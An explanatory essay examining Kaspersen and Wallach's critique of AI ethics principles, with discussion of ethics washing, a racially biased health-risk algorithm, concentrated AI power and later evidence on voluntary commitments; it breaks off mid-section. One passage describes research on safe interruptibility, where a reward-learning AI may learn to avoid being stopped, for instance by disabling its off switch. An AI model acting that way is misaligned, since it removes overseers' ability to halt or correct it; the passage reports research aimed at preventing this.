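# Kaspersen and Wallach's "Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?"

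## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

*Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* is a short essay by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, published on 10 November 2021 by the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit organisation in New York where both were then senior fellows. Kaspersen and Wallach argue that years of discussion about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) have not changed how organisations build and use the technology. Meanwhile, they write, a few actors make the important decisions in private, rules are unclear or missing, and inequality grows. They attribute the failure to a discussion that is too narrow, leads to no action and rarely extends beyond universities.

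The essay is an opinion piece, as much about AI governance as about ethics. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that govern how people may build and use AI. The essay contains no data and names no company, law or product, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence to test its claims.

### The authors and their initiative

Kaspersen came to AI from diplomacy and arms control. According to her Carnegie Council biography, she is a former Norwegian diplomat who worked on geopolitics and international security at the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting. She then headed strategic engagement and new technologies at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and later directed the Geneva office of the United Nations' disarmament arm.

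According to the Carnegie Council's biography of Wallach, he founded two computer consulting companies before he turned to ethics at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He is best known for two books. *Moral Machines* (2009), which he wrote with the philosopher Colin Allen, is about whether engineers could build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Allen summarized the book's argument in a May 2022 Carnegie Council podcast. Engineers could work top-down, by writing explicit moral rules into the machine, or bottom-up, by letting it learn from examples of human behaviour. Allen and Wallach argued that neither approach would be enough alone and proposed a hybrid.

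*A Dangerous Master* (2015) is about the speed of technological change. Wallach summarized the concern behind it in *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), a podcast conversation with Kaspersen six months before the essay. He said that technology develops faster than anyone can set up legal or ethical oversight, and that legislators who try to rein it in are told they do not understand it and will undermine innovation. The essay belongs with this second book, since Kaspersen and Wallach criticize people and institutions in it and do not discuss teaching morality to machines.

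Kaspersen and Wallach directed the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI). In announcing its programmes for 2021, the Carnegie Council (2021) said the initiative aimed to understand how AI affects equality, above all for vulnerable communities, and to propose ways to spread the benefits. Its advisory board included people from universities, technology companies, non-profits and public policy. According to its page, the initiative ran from 2019 to 2024, and both authors are now former fellows. Wallach was still co-director in June 2024, when the Council interviewed him for *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity* (2024) after the re-release of *A Dangerous Master*.

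### The growth of AI ethics principles

The discussion that Kaspersen and Wallach thought inadequate had produced many sets of AI ethics principles. These are published lists of values, such as fairness and transparency, that their writers ask AI developers and users to follow, usually without legal force. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 such documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. The largest groups of issuers were private companies (19), government agencies (18), academic and research institutions (nine) and intergovernmental bodies (eight).

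The AI Ethics Lab in Boston later counted 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, and companies issued more of them than any other group did. The count appears in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a survey of the field. Different teams compiled the two lists, so the difference between 84 and 117 does not reliably measure growth.

The largest figure in circulation, 634, covers much more than principles. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, of Arizona State University, built a database of "soft law" for AI, meaning arrangements that set expectations for conduct without being legally binding. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that they found 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same data on the OECD's website, says that only 20 dated from before 2015 and that governments had started about a third. Kaspersen knew the figure well, having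 interviewed both researchers about it for a Carnegie Council podcast on soft law in July 2021.

People disagreed about whether this volume of work did any good, even within AIEI's own circle. Marchant, who sat on the advisory board, defended soft law in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, which the Carnegie Council published six weeks before the essay. His example was stem cell research. The top academic journals require authors to show that they followed agreed research standards, so scientists who want to publish have a strong reason to comply.

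It's a good example, but it works because the journals control publication, which researchers badly want, and check for compliance. A list of values on a company's website has no such gatekeeper. Kaspersen and Wallach's complaint is strongest against such lists and much weaker against soft law in general.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Two years earlier, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, at the Oxford Internet Institute, had worked out in detail why the lists might fail. AI principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), and many people found this encouraging. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that these principles could not shape AI as they have shaped medicine for decades, because medicine has four supports that AI development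 lacks.

Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose duties are to their shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also want profits, but he answers that they pursue those goals under strict regulation that protects patients and research subjects, and that AI had no unified equivalent.

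Medicine also has a long professional history, and some of its firmest rules were written after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on people. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. They often work in large teams, far from the people their systems affect, and may never find out that a design choice hurt someone.

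Ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases also help a hospital turn "respect autonomy" into a rule that a ward can follow. AI had no equivalent that was proven in commercial settings. Mittelstadt adds that concepts such as fairness and dignity are essentially contested, meaning that people sincerely and reasonably interpret them in rival ways. These interpretations lead to different requirements for a system, so two companies could sign the same principle and build systems that treat the same applicant in opposite ways, without having to admit that they disagreed.

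Finally, software engineers are less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Most countries don't require software engineers to have a licence, and those expelled from a professional association can still work. Mittelstadt cited a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software professionals and students. He also cited a meta-analysis of workplace codes of conduct, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

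A company therefore gives up nothing by signing up to principles and earns some trust, while legislators gain a reason to delay regulation. Mittelstadt still credited principles with raising awareness, and wrote that the approach would count as a success if AI ethics ever led to regulation with clear duties towards users. His proposals included licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and an ethics aimed at companies and business models as well as individual programmers.

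Mittelstadt argued by comparison, and his evidence was about codes of conduct in general. Most AI principles were less than three years old in 2019, too new for anyone to have measured much, so he could give good reasons to expect them to fail but could not yet show that they had.

Much of Kaspersen and Wallach's complaint was already familiar. Others had objected that ethical principles were vague, required nothing of those who signed them and came with no method for putting them into practice. Kaspersen and Wallach's sharpest charge is ethics washing, which means creating "a superficially reassuring but illusory sense" that someone is dealing with the ethical problems, so that a project can go ahead. That charge also had a precedent, though they do not mention Mittelstadt, who cites critics who dismissed industry's initiatives as "virtue signalling" meant to delay regulation.

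Kaspersen and Wallach's definition of the term includes a purpose, to justify pressing on. Yet they introduce it to describe discussions that cover some parts of ethics and neglect harder ones, and well-meaning people often neglect those too. An outsider can check for neglect by reading what a company publishes, but motive is much harder to establish.

### The pandemic

Mittelstadt wrote too early to include Covid-19. From early 2020, many governments turned to contact tracing and to phone software that could help find everyone who had been near an infected person. AIEI took up the subject almost at once. Its podcast list for May 2020 has one episode on contact tracing and the future of health data and another on AI and public health.

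The pandemic was the essay's main reason for urgency in November 2021. Kaspersen and Wallach write that it moved social and economic activity online and greatly sped up the spread of AI into daily life. Governments and health care providers used AI for proximity tracking and contact tracing on an unprecedented scale, and a new economic sector formed around "biodata", their word for the flow of biological and health data. People who lacked internet access, or the skills to judge what they found online, faced the greatest risk and had the least say.

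Kaspersen and Wallach's boldest claim here is that procurement and outsourcing have given leading technology companies "effective control" over many public services and much digital infrastructure. The example that follows does not quite support this. It shows that governments and health care providers deployed AI, but not who was in charge. Contracts would help settle that by showing who owns the data and whether the agency can inspect the system, switch it off, or move to another supplier. The essay cites no contract and names no country, though Kaspersen and Wallach had devoted a podcast episode to public-sector procurement only a month before.

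Wallach's argument about inequality was more developed than the essay shows. In the May 2021 podcast he pointed out that digital companies' share prices had soared during the pandemic while much of the world fell further into debt, and he insisted that the trend predated the virus. Digital markets tend to reward a single winner. When a machine takes over a job, the productivity gains from that job go entirely to the owners of capital. That ownership is concentrated, and he cited an estimate that the top tenth of Americans held 84 per cent of financial instruments. He called AI ethics initiatives well-meaning but "fundamentally weak" against such forces.

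The essay includes none of this reasoning and says only that inequalities "grow at an alarming rate". That is a pity, because the remedy depends on the cause. If Wallach was right that the gap comes mainly from who owns the machines, careful ethical oversight of each AI system would leave most of it in place.

### Four versions of the argument

The essay was one of several pieces in which Kaspersen and Wallach covered the same material within about four months. Kaspersen gave much of it as a talk in September 2021 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The talk came before the essay but looks later because the Carnegie Council didn't post its text until 23 December, as *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (2021). The talk already included, almost word for word, the essay's definition of ethics washing and its passages on the pandemic and on the people whom the discussion leaves out.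 Kaspersen also made the essay's central complaint in the talk, saying that few initiatives had had "any real impact".

Kaspersen had opened her list of points by rejecting the idea that technology evolves on a path of its own, since people make every choice along the way. The published essay leaves this out. She had also named defence among the sensitive fields where organisations were rolling out AI, but the essay keeps only health care, employment and justice. The essay adds that the AI ethics research that makes headlines tends to concern distant existential risks, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

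Wallach's companion article, *Are You Actually Interested in the Ethics of AI?* (19 October 2021), is more personal. He asks readers who work in AI whether they want to improve the world or just get better at justifying what they already do. He thinks people in technology discuss ethics plenty but have become too comfortable doing it. He offers business ethics as a warning. Business schools began teaching it in the hope of making business more ethical, he writes, but their students learned to argue convincingly that their business is ethical "even if it isn't". He cites no study for this. His other example is a company ethics board that has the right mix of gender and geography but never raises a difficult question.

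Wallach thinks the solution starts with humility and the courage to invite critics in. Mittelstadt had been sceptical of relying on such virtues, arguing that employees who put the public before the company often suffer serious personal consequences.

The complaint is bluntest in the Carnegie essay of 10 November: "all the talk about ethics is simply that: talk." That line criticizes discussion in general. The AIEI page explicitly links the complaint to published principles, introducing the essay with a passage about "a plethora of principles and guidance" and their small effect.

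The World Economic Forum, Kaspersen's former employer, published a reworked version on 14 January 2022 in its Davos Agenda series. *We're failing at the ethics of AI. Here's how we make real impact* moves the same point into the body of the text, where Kaspersen and Wallach write that "a surge of principles and guidance" had appeared "without any significant change". They also make the pandemic claim more dramatic, saying, again without a source, that technologies that would have taken five years arrived in six months. They add predictive policing as an example of bias and drop the remark about existential risk. They also drop two of the strongest statements about power in the Carnegie text: that technology companies effectively control many public services, and that decisions are in the hands of a few.

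## What does the essay say is going wrong?

Kaspersen and Wallach make three complaints about the AI ethics debate: it is too narrow, it leads to no action, and it rarely leaves the "ivory tower". Each complaint contains several claims. Their Carnegie Council essay argues for few of these at length, so readers have to fill in some of the reasoning from Kaspersen and Wallach's other pieces.

### A debate that starts too late

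An AI system's life cycle runs from conception, research and design through development to deployment and use. Kaspersen and Wallach write that ethical debate often covers only development and deployment. By the time development begins, people have already decided what the system is for, and many of the problems start with such early decisions.

The essay gives no example, but a good one was published two years earlier. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that large American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, it automatically flagged those with scores in the top 3 per cent.

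The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the help. That is hard to predict, so they assumed it would be the patients with the greatest needs. Need is also hard to measure, so the program's makers used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in. The choice looked reasonable because sick people cost more on average and insurers already record costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination as likely reasons. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

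At the threshold for automatic flagging, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the proportion of Black patients among those flagged for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

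That simulation measures the size of the bias, and a working replacement would probably achieve less. The researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

An ethical review during development could easily have missed the fault. The makers had left race out of the program's data, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the program passed one standard test of fairness. It failed when the researchers compared patients' scores with how ill they were. Mittelstadt had warned that people interpret fairness in conflicting ways, and this program was fair under one interpretation but unfair under another.

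One case can't show that faults of this kind are common. Obermeyer and several co-authors later wrote Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises organisations to start by defining the problem an algorithm is supposed to solve. In a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), they report that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than ones that have the right target but miss it for some groups. That is the experience of one team with a special interest in wrong targets, but it is more evidence than the essay offers.

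Checking the target early also seems feasible. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that identified the least biased of the same three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available.

Kaspersen and Wallach also think that the debate misjudges whether a system is mature enough to avoid failure in "complex adaptive systems", such as hospitals or labour markets. People in these settings respond to one another and to the technology, so a system that did well in a test may do badly in use. The worry is sensible, but Kaspersen and Wallach don't say how to tell when a system is mature. The health-care program would have looked mature by most standards. It was in use nationwide, and the Society of Actuaries had included it in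 an evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms. That evaluation judged accuracy by how well the algorithms predicted costs.

The essay argues that oversight should continue after someone has chosen a course of action, because every option leaves some considerations out and overseers have to deal with those as well. Wallach and Joel Rosenthal, the Carnegie Council's president, say more plainly in *Ethics As We Know it is Gone. It's Time for Ethics Re-envisioned* (2022) that good decisions include addressing the harms the choice itself creates.

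In the health-care case, predicted illness is the better way to choose patients, but a hospital that switches to it will miss some very expensive ones. The patients flagged by predicted illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those flagged by predicted cost. The hospital should find out who the missed patients are and whether they need another kind of help. It should also write down what it gave up, because later auditors will struggle to check for a harm that nobody recorded. That is probably what Kaspersen and Wallach mean when they call this step essential to future verification.

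### Talk, power and the people left out

The second failing is that discussion hasn't changed how organisations use AI. Kaspersen and Wallach give several reasons in a single sentence: rules are unclear or don't exist, commercial and geopolitical interests are diverging, innovation happens in "small, secretive, and private spaces", and a few people make the decisions. They don't explain how these reasons are connected, but the remedy depends on the connection. Experts can draft better rules if the problem is that nobody has worked out the details, but a better draft will run into the same resistance if rules are unclear because powerful companies and states want different things.

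Kaspersen and Wallach blame ignorance as well as power. The people who deploy AI systems often don't understand how they work, and the systems find correlations without identifying causes. Decision-makers use AI because it is available, without first asking what the problem requires. Kaspersen had called this the "AI pixie dust problem" in her talk at CERN.

The claim about procurement, that technology companies now effectively control many public services, belongs with the argument about power. An organisation that buys an AI system also takes on its supplier's design decisions, and may not know what they were. Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are typically proprietary, which makes them hard for independent researchers to examine. In the case they studied, the supplier chose to measure need by cost, and that decision affected who got extra help in hospitals the supplier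 didn't run.

This is a lot of influence, though less than "effective control". The program automatically flagged only the highest scorers. It prompted a doctor to consider enrolment for everyone else above the 55th percentile, and the hospital could in principle have asked for a different target. Suppliers also gain influence from data. In the World Economic Forum version of the essay, Kaspersen and Wallach write that the companies behind pandemic tracking now have huge amounts of personal biodata and no clear rules on how to use or protect it.

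Kaspersen and Wallach write that discussions include vulnerable groups in theory without giving them a meaningful part in decisions, and they call the result "engineered inequity". Their distinction between being consulted and having power is one of the essay's best points. A panel of Black patients might well have told the program's makers that spending is a poor guide to illness. But this would have helped only if the makers had asked before choosing what the program would predict, and if someone had had the power to make them act on the answer. A panel that meets just before launch can comment on little beyond the wording of the letter to patients.

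The essay treats ignorance and ethics washing as one problem, but they need different remedies. The health-care case looks like ignorance. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests a possible lack of knowledge at three levels. Data scientists may not have realised what a cost target would do, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past neglect. The manufacturer's response fits this explanation. When the researchers made contact, the company repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients, confirmed the bias and worked with them on a fix. Training and better tests should help a company like that.

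A company that uses ethics talk as cover already knows enough about ethics. Training may just make it better at the talk, which was Wallach's complaint about business schools. The company will change only if outsiders can inspect its systems and penalise it. In his October 2021 Carnegie Council article, Wallach also describes a group in between, the many people in the industry who are "rationalizing away their doubts". They aren't lying, but they have a motive not to look closely, which a course on fairness won't remove.

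Outsiders can rarely tell whether a program's makers were careless, cynical or fooling themselves, so independent inspection is the safest first remedy. An auditor can find that a program underestimates illness in Black patients without knowing which of these explanations is true.

### The ivory tower and the public

The third failing is that the discussion remains largely academic. Kaspersen and Wallach complain that, apart from headlines about existential risks, most of what the public knows about AI comes from science fiction and blockbuster films. A few examples of algorithmic bias have reached the public. But Kaspersen and Wallach say that non-technical people still tend to assume AI systems are politically neutral, and don't see that a system can reproduce existing inequalities, especially in situations it wasn't built for.

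The "ivory tower" complaint makes more sense if the tower includes company ethics teams and expert panels, and the people outside it are everyone who has to live with the systems. The term would be odd if it meant only academia, because private companies had issued more guidelines than academic institutions had, and the charge of ethics washing is mostly aimed at organisations outside universities.

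Part of the difficulty, according to Kaspersen and Wallach, is that there is no shared vocabulary for discussing how organisations use AI, and no agreed way to measure its effects on people or societies. Clearer writing would help with the vocabulary but only partly with the measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several definitions of algorithmic bias and a growing recognition that no algorithm can satisfy all of them at once. Somebody has to choose among them, however clearly they are explained.

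Kaspersen and Wallach's answer is more informed public debate and serious investment in civic education, which they say could also help with the first two failings. This is the weakest part of their argument, because they have just said that a few people make the decisions in private and that the most vulnerable people have no say even when they are consulted. If that is right, education will mainly help people understand decisions they still can't influence.

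The best reply is that companies are powerful partly because governments let them be. Voters who understand how a hospital or an employer uses AI can demand laws, and governments can impose duties that no company would accept by choice. Education would then be a way for voters to gain power. This reply is plausible and fits the essay's complaint about missing rules.

Still, the value of AI education depends on people knowing which systems affect them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health care already uses algorithms on a large scale "unbeknownst to many". A patient whom the cost-based program passed over had no reason to think a program was involved, and a general course on AI wouldn't have told them. Disclosure has to come before education, or at least alongside it, and the companies with the most to hide are unlikely to disclose voluntarily. Regulation is a more direct approach. In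 Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, Bembeneck, who co-wrote the playbook, calls better regulation one of the best ways to address algorithmic bias.

### Repair, interruption and distant risks

Kaspersen and Wallach call it a "potentially dangerous delusion" to believe that someone can fix an incompetent or immature AI system after its release. In the World Economic Forum version of the essay, they add that a "human on the loop", a person who monitors the system and can step in, won't fix it either.

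The health-care study supports Kaspersen and Wallach on human oversight. The doctors had each patient's records but did little to correct for the risk score's bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection at each level of risk score would have produced 18.3 per cent, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have produced 26.9 per cent.

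However, the study counts against the essay's general point about repair, because it shows that a bad early decision can be reversible. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, and the rest of the program could stay as it was. This was a trial, and when the study appeared the researchers were still hoping to include improvements in a later version.

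The circumstances were unusually good for repair. The researchers had the program's inputs, its outputs and its stated target, the manufacturer cooperated, and a single company could change the product for every customer. None of this helped the patients whom the program had already passed over. Repair is much harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run their own copy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that the risks then spread irreversibly. The claim that we can't count on repair would have been better than "delusion", and it is enough for Kaspersen and Wallach's purposes.

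If a system can't be repaired quickly, someone has to be able to stop it, and the essay lists "safely and securely interrupting an AI system" among the questions that people neglect. Kaspersen explained this point in her talk, where she asked how engineers could build fail-safe and fail-secure mechanisms, so that a system interrupts or protects itself when an unexpected change leads it to cause harm. In a power cut, for example, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure one stays locked to keep intruders out. A hospital would have to make similar choices about an AI system that its staff rely on, since switching it off may also hurt patients.

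This item fits awkwardly in an essay that contrasts "real and imminent" risks with the "hypothetical risks of future AI", because researchers who worry about the hypothetical risks had worked on interruption for years. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents a result by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. A system that learns from rewards may receive less reward whenever an operator stops it, so it may learn to avoid being stopped, for example by disabling the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a system that would learn to act as though nobody would interrupt it again, and so have no reason to resist or seek interruption.

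They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, meets this condition. It rates an action by the best that could follow it, regardless of what the system did next, so interruptions don't lower the rating. A related method called Sarsa does learn from what the system did next, including interruptions, but they showed that an easy modification makes it meet the condition too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda from 2020, the year before the essay, also lists the problem of building systems that won't try to stop their operators from shutting them down.

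Kaspersen asks about ordinary systems in unfamiliar conditions, and Orseau and Armstrong ask about systems that might learn to get round their operators, but all three want a reliable way to stop an AI system. The contrast between present and distant risks is therefore a poor way to sort research problems. It works better as a complaint about how attention and money are shared out, which is how Kaspersen and Wallach developed it a year later.

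In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Kaspersen and Wallach accept that preventing technology from destroying humanity is worthwhile and may need more funding, but ask which other social goods should get less. They also suspect that some AI investors promote talk of distant catastrophe so that the public will tolerate harm today. *Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, objects that caring about the long term doesn't require anyone to ignore the present. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer their question about funding. Work on interrupting AI systems is among the areas where the two camps compete least for money, because it can serve both. Bengio and colleagues now include interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act on their own and that companies already use.

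## Has the evidence since 2021 supported the diagnosis?

Kaspersen and Wallach cited no evidence, but later research by others bears on four of their claims. It mostly supports their views on the weakness of talk about AI ethics and on the concentration of power. It gives little support to their claim that discussing existential risk crowds out concern about present harms. Their general account of what AI can do is out of date, though their complaint about the people who buy AI holds up better.

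### Promises and conduct

Voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges companies to keep, provide the most direct test of whether talk changes conduct. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight such promises, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own systems in search of faults and to report publicly on safety. These promises are more specific than most lists of AI ethics principles, so if talk changes conduct, it should be more likely to do so here.

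In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises' wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. A company got the point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The scorers agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

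The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. Companies did worst on protecting the weights of their unreleased models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Eight companies also scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, for example by paying rewards. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies got those points without making models of that kind.

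Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which is close to the civic education Kaspersen and Wallach wanted. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

The study's main weakness is that it could score only public information. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company didn't disclose work it was doing. Companies have good reasons to keep some of their work on securing model weights private. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report problems, since an unpublicized reward won't attract many reports. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so the promise about weights hardly applies to them.

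The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although it also encrypts messages in a way that prevents anyone from detecting child sexual abuse in them.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, part of what looks like compliance would have happened anyway. The companies did about half of what they promised, so "simply talk" is too harsh a verdict, but two years on nobody could say how much they did because of the promise.

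### Ethics staff and ethics codes

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied the same problem inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of teams responsible for AI ethics, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. Their trouble came from how the companies organised work. Product teams worked to launch dates, so they were unlikely to act on a recommendation that might delay a launch. Managers rewarded measurable results, and the harm an ethics team prevents is hard to measure. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers kept losing the colleagues whose trust they had earned. Since ethics workers had little authority, they had to rely on persuasion and took a personal risk when they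 raised a problem. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Mittelstadt had predicted this risk in 2019.

Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", meaning that a company's policies, daily practice and outcomes diverge. A company can sincerely publish principles and hire people who believe in them, yet still ship the product unchanged. This complicates the charge of ethics washing, because outsiders can't tell such a company from a cynical one. More ethics training wouldn't help it much, but giving the ethics team the power to delay a launch might.

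The sample is small and not random. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since those who declined may have had worse stories to tell or just more cautious employers.

An older experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested an ethics code directly. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body whose code Mittelstadt had discussed. This had no observed effect on their answers. In NC State's announcement of the result (2018), Murphy-Hill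 still called it admirable to maintain a good code, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The experiment shows that reading a code once, with no penalty attached, does little to change how people answer questions about imaginary cases. It didn't test a code that an employer had built into reviews and promotions, and 168 participants are too few to rule out a small effect. It also came out three years before the essay, so Kaspersen and Wallach could have cited it.

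### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence, including the ACM experiment. Munn argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a term such as "sustainability" can cover almost anything, and even the oil and gas industry uses it to promote AI. They are isolated because they exist within an industry that has deeper ethical failings and is staffed by graduates whose degrees barely covered ethics. They are toothless because companies face no consequences for ignoring them. Google announced an outside council in 2019 to check its projects against its principles, but the council had no power to stop a project.

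Munn argues that AI ethics principles are dangerous because they take money and people away from better work, such as broader work on systems of oppression or narrower work on accuracy and auditing.

Elettra Bietti had criticised this kind of dismissal a year earlier in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. Bietti (2021) calls it "ethics bashing" and considers it as mistaken as ethics washing. Bietti argues that law can't replace ethics, because people can't write, interpret or apply a law without making moral judgements. Bietti is responding to the popular view that society should replace ethics with law because law is enforceable.

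Bietti's discussion of surveillance shows why this matters in practice. One person may object to surveillance because people who feel watched censor themselves and don't develop freely. That person could accept data collection that gives people new opportunities, as long as everyone gets a fair share. A second person may object because the data leads to discrimination, and would want rules that reduce those harms. A third may think that secret monitoring is disrespectful in itself, and would ban nearly all of it. Each objection leads to a different law, and a legislator who refuses to discuss ethics has no good way to choose between them.

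Munn's criticism of the lists and Bietti's defense of the reasoning are compatible, and both are right. In the same article, Bietti also criticizes corporate ethics, arguing that philosophers on a company's payroll mostly end up serving the company and that morality itself calls for effective laws and outside checks. Munn's own remedy needs ethics too. For example, an auditor of the health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would first have had to decide whether fairness meant equal accuracy about costs or equal treatment of equally sick people.

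Munn's claim that ethical principles are dangerous is harder to accept. It assumes that the people who write them would otherwise audit systems or draft laws, but many would probably do neither.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the first claim. Talk without enforcement seems to change little, and ethics staff's accounts of their own work help to explain why. But the best study found a good deal of promised activity as well as large gaps, and none of the evidence shows that ethical argument is useless to the people who make enforceable rules.

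### Who builds AI

The evidence most strongly supports the claim about concentrated power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, gives figures for 2025. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable AI models. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13.

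The panel took these numbers from other researchers. The cluster figures cover only known clusters, and a cluster's location doesn't settle who owns it or who may use it. Deciding which models are "notable" involves judgement, and the label leaves out thousands of minor models that people build on top of the major ones. The imbalance is so large that these limitations are unlikely to overturn it.

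The supply of chips is also concentrated, though in different places. Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in Europe builds the machines needed to make them. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market. The few countries that are home to one of these companies can therefore have leverage over the industry even if they have little computing power.

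The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also supports the essay's remark about "small, secretive, and private spaces". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Private firms often make the decisions about training data, safeguards and when a model is safe enough to release.

All this evidence comes from one point in time, so it doesn't show whether power has become more concentrated since 2021. It is also little help in judging the essay's boldest claim, effective control of public services, which still depends on the contracts' terms.

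### Existential risk and present harms

Many critics have since made the third claim in a stronger form than Kaspersen and Wallach did. In their Carnegie Council essay, they complain that headline-grabbing research "tends to focus on far-horizon existential risks", but they don't quite say that worry about those risks drives out worry about nearer ones. If the later critics are wrong about that, the essay's complaint matters much less.

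Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

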